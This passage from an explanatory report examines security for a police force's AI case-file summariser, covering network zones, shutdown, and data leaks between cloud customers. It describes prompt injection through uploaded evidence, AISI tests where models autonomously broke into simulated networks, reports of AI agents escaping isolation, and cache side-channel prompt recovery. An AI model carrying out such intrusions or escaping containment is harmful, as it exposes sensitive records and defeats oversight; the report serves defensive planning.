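A more skilled intruder might find a flaw in the application and exploit it with a request that the gateway lets through. The intruder would then control the application and could use the sign-ins of any detectives working at the time to fetch files that those detectives may open, but could not alter a record, copy the whole database, erase earlier log entries or contact an unlisted server. The intruder could still pass stolen text back to the sergeant's computer as if it were an answer, so Marlshire's egress rules must cover officers' computers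 as well. Segregation would not prevent this break-in, but it would limit the loss to files that a few people could read and give Marlshire more time to notice.

### Attacks that use permitted routes

Segregation doesn't block a thief who has a detective's password and an approved computer, because the thief uses only connections on the allow list. It helps a little by forcing the thief through the gateway, which can limit the number of questions and record them. Otherwise, Marlshire has to rely on strong sign-in checks, narrow permissions and someone noticing unusual activity, such as a burglary detective's account being used to read about informants.

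Prompt injection also travels along permitted routes. Once an officer has uploaded a suspect's hostile message as evidence, the indexing program copies it and the application may give it to the model. The firewalls allow these transfers, so the zones can only limit the damage. A read-only interface stops the model from changing records, and egress control stops the application from sending files to an address in the message. Microsoft warns that when an AI tool has too many permissions, an attacker who takes it over can move on to other systems. Marlshire would lose much of the benefit of its zones if it later let the summariser send emails or update cases.

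Updates and remote support also need openings. Closing them all would leave the system running with known flaws, and the NCSC wants organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. An internal update server is a reasonable compromise. It downloads software from a few named suppliers, checks that the files are genuine and passes them to the other zones, so the application never contacts the suppliers itself. For remote support, Marlshire could open a connection for one named engineer, record the session and close it afterwards. Temporary firewall rules often become permanent, so each needs an expiry date.

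### Cloud, on-site or disconnected

Marlshire rents its language model, so at least one connection must leave its network. A private cloud connection carries that traffic without using the public internet, and the supplier can refuse requests that arrive any other way. Refusing them would stop someone at home from using a stolen service identity to query the force's model. But the questions and retrieved passages still reach the supplier's computers, where Marlshire's firewalls have no effect.

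An on-site server would let Marlshire control every zone. The force could download an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy and run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that organisations can host such models privately, with no data returning to the developer. But Marlshire would have to buy, maintain and monitor the hardware. A neglected server in a police station may well be less safe than a well-run cloud service.

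A network with no outside connection gives the strongest protection against remote theft, but it suits the summariser badly. Case files change every day, so staff would have to carry new ones in on a storage device or install a one-way hardware link. Software updates would arrive the same way and could bring in malicious code. Officers would also have to go to a particular room to ask a question. These limits might be acceptable for a single covert investigation with a fixed set of documents. For everyday use, detectives would probably find a way round them, perhaps by pasting files into a chatbot on the ordinary network.

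The choice also affects which advice applies. The NSA guidance is for organisations that run AI systems on their own premises or in a private cloud, and it excludes those that only use a system someone else has deployed. It would cover an on-site summariser but not an officer's use of Copilot. Marlshire's present arrangement, with its own application and a rented model, falls between these two cases.

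### AI-driven intruders

AISI builds simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test how far AI models can carry an attack without human help. These tests are relevant to network segregation because an automated attacker can try far more routes than most criminals would.

"The Last Ones" is a cyber range with about 20 machines on four subnets, or sections of a network. The model starts inside the network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), its goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, similar to what a thief would want from a police force. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's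 *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10.

Attempts are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a full-length run at roughly $85 for two earlier Claude models. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers this range and an industrial one, found that models got further as their computing budget grew, with no sign of levelling off.

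The subnets did not stop these models, but the network was an easy target. AISI had built a chain of weaknesses into it for the models to find. The network had no defenders or defensive tools, and the models were not penalised for setting off alerts.

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced results from a harder range, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company with separate systems of user accounts for its corporate, management and research networks. AISI planted no route through it. The models had a network connection but no account, and had to obtain the scrambled password of the research network's administrator. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack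 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run.

This network was better protected than the first. Its machines had automated protection, but nobody, human or AI, was there to respond to an attack. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. Most importantly for segregation, a misconfigured router let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge. The result therefore doesn't show that AI can defeat correctly configured zones, but it does show how easily zones can be misconfigured, since specialists had built this network and the NCSC had helped to review its security design.

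Other evaluators have found clearer limits. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported no successful attacks by that model on fully hardened targets, though Irregular and AISI may not mean the same thing by "hardened". *AgentCyberRange* (2026) found that AI systems could advance through company-like internal networks but could not reliably complete a whole attack, and that they left warning signs when they faced defences. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites a similar NCSC observation from March that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Both findings predate the Astra models. Even so, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the Zero Energy result is no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also notes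 that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

Zones delay an intruder and make them attempt connections that fail, but this helps Marlshire only if somebody is watching. Fifteen hours could pass within a single unmonitored weekend. The Police Digital Service requires round-the-clock monitoring and a set time for responding to attacks, although its standard was due for review in November 2026.

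None of these tests measures how much harm segregation itself prevents. To find out, researchers would need to run the same attacks on a flat and a divided version of one network, with the same defenders, and compare how many records the attackers took. AISI's two ranges differ in too many other ways to provide that comparison. The case for segregation rests mainly on the fact that a firewall stops the connections it refuses. This is a good reason to divide the network, but Marlshire can't use it to judge whether a sixth or seventh zone would be worth the money.

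### Testing the separation and stopping the system

A diagram of the zones shows only what the designers intended. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* mentions incidents during 2026 in which AI agents that their developers thought were isolated broke into outside systems. In response to such incidents, the NCSC warned that relying on detection after the event would not be enough. Marlshire should therefore test its own separation by trying to break it before an attacker does.

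The simplest test is to attempt, from each zone, connections that the table does not permit, including connections to the internet. Testers should then take control of the application, as an intruder might, and see which files they can read and whether they can get a fake case file out of the force. This second test matters because a service identity can have far too much access even when the firewalls work perfectly. The NSA recommends bringing in outside specialists before an AI system goes live. Marlshire should repeat the tests after any significant change.

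AI can help with this work. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and found a cloud misconfiguration that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Marlshire might miss a fault like that if it checked only its firewall rules, because an impersonator uses connections that the rules allow.

If an attack gets through, staff need to isolate the system quickly. NSA advises having a way to block suspicious users immediately and, in a major incident, to cut all inbound connections to the AI system. That would lock out an intruder working through the gateway, but malicious software already on the application server could keep reading files. Marlshire should also be able to cut the application's outgoing connections and cancel its service identities. Staff should avoid switching the server off immediately, because its memory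 may contain evidence of what the intruder did.

Someone must have the authority to disconnect an AI system at any hour. Chismon cautions that automated defences can break live systems, and suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first. Disconnecting the summariser may be a good one to start with, because detectives can read the files themselves. Disconnecting face search while officers are using it to identify a suspect would be a harder decision, and a person should probably make it.

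Marlshire should rehearse the shutdown, including how detectives would work without the summariser. Before reconnecting the summariser, the force should restore it from a clean copy and replace every credential it held. Otherwise, an attacker who had copied those credentials could get back in through a permitted route.

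## How can data leak between customers of a shared AI service?

When a detective's question leaves Marlshire's network, the cloud supplier processes it on computers that may also be serving banks, schools and other people's chatbots.

A shared model that only answers questions can't retain what one customer asked and repeat it to the next, though people often worry that it will. Training sets the model's weights and answering doesn't change them, so a question about a burglary suspect isn't stored in them. Two customers can share weights without seeing each other's questions, just as two people can use the same dictionary without learning which words the other looked up. A chatbot can refer back to earlier messages because the application around it saves them and sends them to the model again with each new one.

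Data can pass between customers by several routes. The supplier may later train the model on what customers typed, the software around the model may send saved material to the wrong person, or customers' data may mix in the memory of machines they share. Anyone with an ordinary account can try some of these routes, but others require running a program on the same machine or working for the supplier.

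### When customers' data ends up in the weights

A supplier that trains its next model on customers' questions uses their words to set the weights that every customer will share. Text leaks if the model memorises a passage and another customer types something that makes the model repeat it. Language models do memorise some of their training text and can repeat it word for word, most readily when the same passage occurs many times. A model would probably not memorise a witness's address mentioned once among billions of other sentences. It would be more likely to memorise a paragraph that officers paste into every document in a long investigation. Such a leak would be hard to trace because it might appear months later in a new version of the model. A promise not to train on police data prevents this kind of leak for as long as the supplier keeps it.

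Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, specialised collection of text. Suppose a company fine-tunes a summariser on case files from Marlshire and four neighbouring forces, and supplies it to all five. The model's weights may now contain names and phone numbers from Marlshire's files. If a detective in another force begins a sentence that resembles a Marlshire file, the model may finish it with a real person's name. The records system can't block this because the detective isn't opening a file.

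The danger is greater here than in general training because the collection is small, the model may be trained on it several times, and much of it consists of details that occur nowhere else. Deleting the original file afterwards does not remove its contents from the weights. The company would normally have to retrain the model without that file, which matters to a force that must destroy records after a set period. Removing names before training helps, but the details of an unusual crime can still identify a victim. Even if a model never reproduces a record, someone may be able to work out that the record was in its training data, a technique called membership inference. Few forces may face this problem if Calder and colleagues are right that most police tools will need little such training.

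### Faults in the software around the model

In March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after some users saw titles from other people's chat histories. OpenAI traced the fault to an open-source library called redis-py. Its servers kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, so they did not have to check the main database for every request. The company's statement, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Admits ChatGPT Leaked Some Payment Data, Blames Open-Source Bug*, says the first message of a new conversation may also have appeared in another user's history if both people were active at around the same time. The bug may also have exposed payment-related information about 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

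The fault was outside the model, and data could leak without an attack if someone opened ChatGPT at the wrong moment. The incident is old and OpenAI supplied a patch, but AI applications still keep temporary stores of this kind. A police chat title such as "arrest plan for Friday" could do harm even if the conversation itself stayed private. BlueLeaks also exposed data from many police bodies through a failure in ordinary shared software.

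A shared document index can also leak data through a simple mistake. Suppose Marlshire's supplier keeps passages from several forces' files in one index and labels each passage with its owner. The application should search only the passages with Marlshire's label. If a developer leaves that condition out of a query, or an import attaches the wrong label, the search will run without an error and return another force's passages. The summariser will then blend them into its answer.

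Combining data with different access restrictions in one index can cause leaks if developers handle it carelessly, according to OWASP, an organisation that publishes software security advice. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of security in systems that connect models to outside tools and data, cites this warning and suggests giving each customer a separate store. It also suggests attaching proof of the customer's identity to every request and having each component check it before returning data. If one component missed the check, another might still catch the error.

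The supplier's staff may be able to read questions and answers in its logs, perhaps to investigate a fault or suspected misuse. Data can leak this way if the supplier keeps the text in a form that staff can read and someone with access is dishonest, is careless or has their password stolen. For example, an engineer might attach Marlshire's log to another customer's fault report. Encrypting the stored logs protects against a stolen disk but not against an employee whose tools decrypt them automatically.

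### How a fast reply can give away a question

Data can also leak through a less obvious route, the reuse of stored computation. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before answering, it must process every token of the prompt, which is everything the application sends, including the standing instructions and the question. The same opening always produces the same intermediate results, so a service can save computing time by storing them in a key-value cache, or KV cache, and reusing them when another prompt starts in the same way. Marlshire's supplier therefore does not have to reprocess the summariser's long standing instructions for every detective.

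*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) explains how the serving software finds a match. It cuts the prompt into blocks and gives each block a code:

h₀ = H(block 0), h₁ = H(h₀, block 1), h₂ = H(h₁, block 2), and so on.

H is a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short code. Each code depends on the one before it, so changing a single word prevents a match for that block and every block after it. The formula doesn't include the customer's identity, so if two customers send the same opening, they get the same codes, and the service reuses the work it did for the first customer to serve the second.

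The second customer also gets a faster reply, which creates a side channel. Someone who guesses the opening of another customer's prompt and gets an unusually quick answer can infer that another person recently sent the same text. This works only if the two customers share a cache, the guess matches the original from its first token, and the stored work is still in the cache. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers say they keep it for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

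The need to match from the beginning protects many prompts. An outsider who wanted to know whether Marlshire had asked about a particular suspect would first have to reproduce the summariser's standing instructions exactly, along with any retrieved passages that the application puts before the question. But standing instructions can leak, and other customers who buy the same product may have seen them.

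*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how long an OpenAI model took to reply when one user sent it the same prompt 25 times in a row. Six replies took between 0.032 and 0.039 seconds, and the other 19 took at least 0.076. The slow repeats probably went to servers that had not yet stored the prompt.

A single fast reply could be chance, because server load and network delays vary. Gu and colleagues therefore played both victim and attacker and compared two sets of timings. For the first set, the victim's account sent a prompt made of random letters, and the attacker's account then sent a prompt with the same opening. For the second, an account sent a random prompt that nobody had used before. If a service doesn't share stored work between the accounts, the two sets of timings should be similar.

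The researchers compared the two sets of timings using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the shares of replies that have arrived by any given moment. Suppose an auditor times ten prompts with a shared opening and ten new prompts. After 0.05 seconds, seven of the prompts with a shared opening have received a reply, but none of the new prompts has, so the gap is 0.7. If the gap never grows wider, 0.7 is the test result. Without caching, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur by chance about six times in a thousand.

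Gu and colleagues were much stricter. They collected 250 timings of each kind and set a threshold of a one in 100 million probability that the result arose by chance, which they tightened further when they ran several tests on the same service. Ten timings of each kind could never meet that standard, because even if all ten prompts with shared openings had been faster than every new prompt, chance alone would produce that result about once in 185,000 attempts.

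### What the researchers recovered

In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers. They detected caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across all customers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared cached work only within a customer's organisation, as both companies stated in their documentation. Each test of a chat model cost less than $9.

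At OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the cache shared by everyone belonged to an embedding model. Embedding models turn a passage into a list of numbers that a search program can compare, and developers commonly use them to build indexes like Marlshire's. The indexing program may therefore send an embedding model the text of every case file. A criminal with a copy of an incriminating ledger could, in principle, have submitted its first pages to see whether the police had just indexed them. But the researchers detected sharing on these two services only when the victim's account had sent the text 25 times, and a force would usually index a document once. Detection also became less reliable with shorter text, until it was no better than guessing for prompts well below about 1,000 tokens.

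The researchers told the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper appeared.

Gu and colleagues could test a guessed prompt, but they could not reconstruct an unknown one. To do that, an attacker would have to guess the next token, check it and repeat, and one mistake would prevent every later match. Repeating a check doesn't help much, because the first check puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, and a fast reply after that may reflect only that guess.

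In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed prompts on a server they controlled. The attacker used a second language model to suggest likely next tokens, then used the order of replies to identify correct guesses. The serving software, SGLang, gave priority to waiting requests that matched the most stored text, so a correct guess could be answered before incorrect ones. When the attacker knew nothing in advance, the attack recovered all or part of the prompt in 95% of cases. This rose to 99% when the attacker knew the template and wanted only the details that a user had filled in. In one case, the attacker recovered a person's sex, age, weight and height from a health-advice template with 60 requests.

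The template result is more worrying for police. If a supplier sells the same summariser to many customers, one of them may know all its fixed text and have only the names and addresses left to guess. Unusual words are harder to guess. The token "Frank" took 4,093 requests without background knowledge, but only 24 with it. The attack might fail on a suspect's rare surname, unless the attacker already had that suspect in mind.

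The laboratory setting also favoured the attackers. Wu and colleagues tested a fairly small model, Llama2-13B, on one graphics processor. The attack recovered less text with more than 200 simulated users, because their requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory sooner. The researchers did not try it on a public cloud, where a guess might go to a different machine from the one holding the victim's prompt. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Gu and colleagues. Shared caches existed on live services, but reading an unknown prompt through one required conditions an outsider could not count on.

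### Resellers can undo the providers' fixes

Commercial providers now limit their caches to one organisation, workspace or account, according to Sun and Xiao. *CacheProbe* (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found that all three kept accounts separate when customers used them directly. In 2024, Fireworks was one of the seven providers that shared caches across all customers.

The separation failed when *CacheProbe* reached the same providers through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests on to many model providers. Every test across accounts showed reuse at Groq. Timings gave strong evidence of sharing at Fireworks, and 4.8% of requests across accounts showed sharing at OpenAI.

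*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) explains how data can leak between customers of a shared gateway. The gateway distinguishes between its customers but often forwards their requests through a single account of its own, so the model provider sees one customer and lets all the requests share a cache. To test for this, the researchers sent a long new text from one account, Alice's, then the same text from Bob's account and again from Alice's. As a check, they then sent an unrelated text from Bob's. Five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI reported 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0 reused tokens for the four requests. The second number shows that Bob's request reused work done for Alice. Bob doesn't need to time anything, because the reused-token count comes back with the answer.

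All five gateways leaked in the same way with Anthropic's models when customers shared an upstream account. None assigned customers separate provider accounts by default. The researchers also listed 28 popular models on OpenRouter and found sharing between customers for 12. One showed no sharing on the route they tried, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested. On one route, sharing occurred in all five trials with OpenRouter's own credentials and in none when each customer supplied separate credentials.

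Sun and colleagues recovered eight consecutive words of a secret they had planted on a live service. They knew each word was one of four, which made this far easier than recovering a detective's question. Still, the test shows that token-by-token recovery can work outside a laboratory if the counts are precise and the requests keep reaching the same cache.

Police software companies can create the same problem even if they don't call themselves gateways. A company might sell a summariser to 20 forces and pay for the model through one account. Marlshire would have its own login and contract, but the model provider might treat all 20 forces as a single customer. The likely snooper would then be a corrupt officer in another force. The risk would be greater if the company also served solicitors or private investigators through that account.

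How many separate caches a company can get depends on the provider. Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, and that customers can't simply buy another organisation online. Anthropic separates them by workspace, with a limit of 100 per organisation, when customers use its service directly, but only by organisation when they use it through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. England and Wales have 43 territorial forces, so one company could give each its own Anthropic workspace, but it would soon run out if every specialist unit wanted one too. A covert unit might want its own because other officers on a shared force account could probe the cache for the unit's questions.

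Sun and Xiao found that delaying fast replies until they look like slow ones does not fix the leak on common serving software, because the time saved on one request still lets those waiting behind it finish sooner. In one test, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can put harmless requests of their own in the queue and watch when they finish.

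Sun and Xiao replayed recorded traffic on one server at up to half its capacity. For texts of at least 256 tokens, a single probe achieved an "advantage" of 0.98 or more. Advantage is the chance of recognising a stored text minus the chance of mistaking a new one for a stored one. The attack is less reliable on busy services, where another customer's request may enter the queue at the critical moment. Random delays helped only when they averaged roughly nine to 16 times the time saved, which would noticeably slow the service.

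Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of users that needs protection from the others. A salt is an extra value that the software includes when it calculates the first block's code. Marlshire and a neighbouring force could then send identical text and get different codes, so neither would match the other's stored work. Whoever knows which users belong to which customer must supply the right salt, and for a police product that may be the software company.

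Estimates differ widely on how much limiting cache sharing between customers reduces efficiency. *CachePrune* (2026) says that turning off sharing between users loses most of the efficiency gained from caching. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that its selective system handled up to 2.66 times as much work as systems that isolate customers. Both papers propose alternatives to full isolation, so the researchers had reason to test workloads where isolation is inefficient. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, modelled an overhead of 1.7–2.5% when customers share only the public opening of a prompt. The loss depends on how much text different customers have in common. A separate cache for one police force would probably keep most of the efficiency gain, because its detectives all use the same standing instructions.

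### Leaks through a shared machine

The other routes require more access than a chat window gives. Graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, have small areas of fast working memory. If a chip doesn't clear this memory between programs, the next program may be able to read data the previous one left there.

Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a security company's account of its own discovery, describes a flaw in chips from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination that can leak data between users. In the company's demonstration, one program read another user's conversation with a language model. This worked even when the two programs ran in separate containers, software packages meant to keep programs apart on one machine. According to SC Media, one AMD graphics card leaked about 181 megabytes for each question to the model.

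To use this flaw, an attacker needs to run a program on the same vulnerable chip as the victim. A customer who rents part of a graphics processor might be able to do that, as might malicious software on a force's own AI server, but a customer who can only send questions to a model cannot. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, is not on the list of affected manufacturers, which limited the risk to large cloud services.

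A different flaw affected the NVIDIA Container Toolkit in 2025. The toolkit connects containers to graphics processors, and many cloud services depend on it. Wiz, the cloud security company that found the flaw, explains in *NVIDIAScape* that a malicious container could break out and take full control of the machine, letting an attacker read or change the data and models of every other customer on the same hardware. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity and affected all versions of the toolkit up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA confirmed in an advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), that a successful attack might expose information and allow data to be tampered with.

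Wiz reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin in July. An attacker can use the flaw only if a supplier lets customers run their own containers on shared machines, or if the attacker can get a malicious container onto those machines. Wiz describes no criminal use of this flaw, but says its researchers had used similar ones a few months earlier to reach sensitive customer data at two cloud services, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz sells cloud security, so it has an interest in alarming people, but its advice is sensible. Suppliers should not rely on containers alone to separate customers, and should add a stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer.

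### Which routes have the strongest evidence?

The table ranks the routes by how well the evidence shows that data can cross from one customer to another, starting with the strongest.

| Route | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Application fault | Ordinary use at the wrong moment | Real incident: ChatGPT in March 2023 |
| Container escape | A malicious container on shared hardware | Researchers reached customer data on live services; the 2025 NVIDIA flaw was a demonstration |
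| Computation cache | A shared cache and a correct guess at the opening | Experiments on live services and in laboratories |
| Leftover processor memory | A program on the same vulnerable chip | Laboratory demonstration |
| Memorised fine-tuning data | Access to a model trained on another customer's records | Memorisation is known from experiments on language models; a leak between forces is plausible |
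| Shared document index | A missing permission check or a wrong label | Plausible; OWASP warns of it |
| Training on customers' questions | Training, memorisation and a prompt that draws the text out | Plausible |
| Supplier staff and logs | Readable logs and a dishonest, careless or compromised employee | Plausible |

A route low in the table can still be a serious risk. The case for the last three routes rests on how these services work, but a wrong label in an index is an easy mistake and could expose whole documents, whereas a cache probe usually only confirms a guess.

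None of the incidents and experiments described here involved police data in a shared AI model. This is limited reassurance, because the cache researchers deliberately used random letters, public datasets and planted secrets. A force might also never notice a real probe, since its own answers would be unaffected. The supplier could more easily spot one by looking for accounts that repeatedly send long prompts and ask for only one token in reply. But Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker could make these requests look like those of an honest customer sorting documents in bulk.

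## What does a dedicated model protect, and what does it leave exposed?

A dedicated model can block several of these leaks, but how many depends on what the supplier has set aside for the customer. Marlshire could run its summariser in at least six ways, and a salesperson might call most of them "private".

### Six ways to run the summariser

The weakest option is a consumer account, which anyone can open with an email address. The supplier may train on the conversations unless the user opts out, and Marlshire cannot enforce its own settings or read the logs.

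Marlshire could instead become a tenant on a shared model, with its own accounts, settings and stored files. In one common version, Microsoft hosts and manages the model and the machines, and gives the customer's software an address to send questions to.

Reserved capacity guarantees Marlshire a certain number of answers a minute. This is mainly a promise about speed. A supplier might keep that promise by setting machines aside for Marlshire, or by giving it priority on shared machines.

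A private fine-tuned model has weights that nobody else may query. Marlshire would start from an existing model because, as the College of Policing explains, training a large language model from scratch takes far more data than forces have. The tuned model may still run on shared hardware. Single-customer hardware keeps other customers' programs off the machines, but the model on it may have the same weights everyone uses, and the supplier's engineers still run the equipment.

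Finally, Marlshire could host an open-weight model itself, on its own server or in a rented part of a cloud. Police1's *Choosing the right environment for AI software solutions*, a guide for American police chiefs by an executive at an AI supplier, compares a shared service to a rented flat and an on-site server to a private house. The comparison suits maintenance, which falls to the owner of a server as it does to the owner of a house, but it is less useful for security. One missing line of code in a shared service can give a customer access to another customer's data, a risk that tenants in a block of flats don't usually face.

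In the table, "closes" means other customers (or the supplier, in the rows about the supplier) can no longer use the route. "Narrows" means a leak would also require a broken promise or another fault. "Open" means the arrangement alone changes little.

| Leak route | Consumer account | Tenant on a shared model | Reserved capacity | Private fine-tuned model | Single-customer hardware | Self-hosted on the force's own machines |
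|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' questions | Open | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Closes |
| Memorised fine-tuning data | Open | Open | Open | Closes | Open | Closes |
| Application fault or wrong index label | Open | Open | Open | Open | Narrows | Closes |
| Computation cache | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Closes | Closes |
| Flaws in shared chips or containers | Open | Open | Open | Open | Closes | Closes |
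| Supplier's staff and logs | Open | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows | Closes |

Reserved capacity prevents exposure through shared hardware if it comes with separate machines. Single-customer hardware and self-hosting help with application faults only if the application and its index are moved there too.

No arrangement in the table protects Marlshire from its own users. Officers would still share a cache, an index and a log. If the force fine-tuned a private model on covert cases, a detective with no right to open those files might get names from them in an answer. A thief with a sergeant's password could still ask the same questions, and a suspect's hostile message would work just as well on a private model.

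### What suppliers promise and what they enforce

A tenant relies heavily on the contract. For models that Microsoft runs on its Foundry platform, it promises that neither other customers nor model makers such as OpenAI can see a customer's questions and answers. It also promises not to use those questions and answers to train general models without permission, and to keep a customer's fine-tuned model for that customer alone.

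However, Microsoft may keep some of the text. Its software checks for signs of misuse and may select a sample of a customer's questions and answers for review, usually by another AI model and sometimes by employees. The store for human reviewers separates customers only logically, by a label on each request. Because case files describe threats, drugs and sexual violence, a detective's legitimate question is probably more likely to set off such a check than a bank clerk's. Some customers can apply to switch off the storage and human review, though automated checks may continue. They can then confirm the change by checking that the "ContentLogging" setting is "false". Marlshire should apply and confirm the change before it sends any case files.

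Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers other companies' models on its Bedrock platform. AWS's *Data protection* explains that AWS keeps these companies away from customers' text by copying each company's software into accounts that the company cannot enter. This technical barrier is stronger than a promise not to look, but customers have to take AWS's word for how it set up the accounts.

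AWS also lets customers turn off storage of their questions and answers, but not for every model. According to the November 2026 version of AWS's *Data retention*, anyone using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 without a special exemption had to let AWS keep the text for up to 30 days and make it available for human review. The older Claude Opus 4.8 worked with no retention. If Marlshire turned storage off, Bedrock would not send its questions to the newer models, so a force may have to choose between the best summaries and the shortest retention.

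AWS's documents differ on what its staff may read. *Data retention* allows them to review any request to these models, whereas *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* mentions only text that an automated check has flagged. AWS also checks images for apparent child sexual abuse, and may block the request, examine the image and report it to the authorities. An investigator who submitted images seized as evidence could trigger these steps.

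The terms can change quickly. In June 2026, AWS's *Data retention* required customers who wanted certain models to let AWS share their text with the models' makers. By November, AWS no longer shared text with the makers and carried out any required review itself. That change benefited customers, but the next one may not, so a force needs to recheck the terms after signing.

A contract lets a force claim damages or end the deal after a supplier breaks a promise. Technical separation makes a leak harder to cause, even by accident. Marlshire needs a contract even if it pays for separate hardware, because the hardware won't stop an engineer from copying a log.

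The way a system is described can also obscure how it works. South Yorkshire Police tested an assistant that summarises case files, builds timelines and looks for inconsistencies between statements. *AI assistants in policing*, a summary from the Police STAR Fund, the police grant scheme that paid for the assistant, describes "open-source, licence-free AI tools" that don't rely on commercial vendors. *Building an AI Assistant to Halve Police Case File Prep Time*, an account by the developer, Fuzzy Labs, says that only the surrounding tools are open source. The model is OpenAI's 4.1 Nano, and the system runs in the force's Microsoft tenancy. The developer says that no case data leaves this tenancy, but the public can't tell from this whose machines process the questions or who else uses those machines.

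### The police cloud guideline

Police Digital Service's *Using Cloud Services for Law Enforcement Data Guideline* (version 1.0, 24 January 2026) covers these questions for cloud services in general but does not mention AI models. It is labelled guidance but sets out "minimum requirements". In place of an explanation of how forces must comply, it has only a drafting note telling them to adapt the text to local policy. It does not cover information that the government classifies as SECRET or above.

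A force first assesses how much harm a disclosure would do and decides how much risk it will accept. It then identifies the type of hosting. Examples range from a British service with only British support staff, through British hosting with support from the EU or the United States, to hosting abroad. The location of support staff matters because a company can keep files in London and still let an engineer in Seattle open them during a support call. An AI supplier may also process questions in a different country from the one where it stores files. Under Microsoft's "Global" option for Foundry, for example, stored data stays in the chosen region, but Microsoft may process questions anywhere it runs the model.

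The force next assesses the service against the NCSC's 14 cloud security principles, one of which is separation between customers. It must also complete a data protection impact assessment and put the security requirements into the contract. The largest suppliers may refuse to change their terms, in which case Police Digital Service expects the force to show that it tried to change them and to record why it went ahead.

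Further controls apply when a supplier is foreign or may process data abroad. Auditors must inspect the sites that store police data and assess the companies that process it. The force's vetting officers decide which background checks the supplier's staff need, and the system should give access only to people who have passed them. Forces should consider sending the supplier's access logs to their own monitoring system, which might reveal an engineer opening files without permission. The advice also covers support calls, during which an engineer could take a screenshot of a decrypted file.

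Some of this is hard to apply to a shared AI model. A supplier might agree to vet the ten engineers who look after Marlshire's database, but it is much less likely to vet everyone who maintains a model for thousands of customers, or to let a police auditor inspect every data centre that might process a question. Both requests become realistic with single-customer hardware in one named building, which is an advantage separate from any protection against leaks between customers.

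### Who holds the key?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it, but it gives little protection from a supplier that holds the key. If the supplier might have to hand over data under foreign law, Police Digital Service advises the force to encrypt the files with keys that are held in the UK and that only the force controls. The supplier could then hand over only scrambled text.

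Terms like "bring your own key" can be misleading. The guideline uses the phrase for keys that the customer supplies and controls, but in many products the customer places the key in the supplier's key store, where the supplier's software can use it. Microsoft's Customer Key, for example, adds a layer to Microsoft's own encryption of stored data, but Microsoft's services can still process the files. It is important to know whether the supplier's software can ever unlock a file without asking the force.

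Microsoft's *What is Double Key Encryption (DKE)?* describes a stricter product. Opening a document requires two keys, one stored by Microsoft and one held by the customer, so Microsoft can't read the document on its own. Copilot can't read it either, whether it is in storage or open on an officer's screen. Customers also can't search within these documents online or edit them together in a browser. Microsoft suggests using DKE for only the most sensitive data, around 5% of a typical organisation's total.

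Copilot is excluded because of how language models work. The model turns words into numbers and multiplies them by its weights. Encryption is meant to remove every visible pattern from the text, so a model given encrypted text would produce nonsense. Someone has to decrypt a witness statement before the model can summarise it. Some mathematical methods can calculate directly on encrypted data, but they are still far too slow for everyday use with a large language model.

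Marlshire could therefore encrypt its case files so that the cloud supplier can't read them, and still expose them one passage at a time, because the summariser decrypts each passage and sends it to the supplier's model. It is still worthwhile for the force to hold its own keys, because they protect the files nobody has asked about. A thief at the supplier would get today's questions but not the whole archive.

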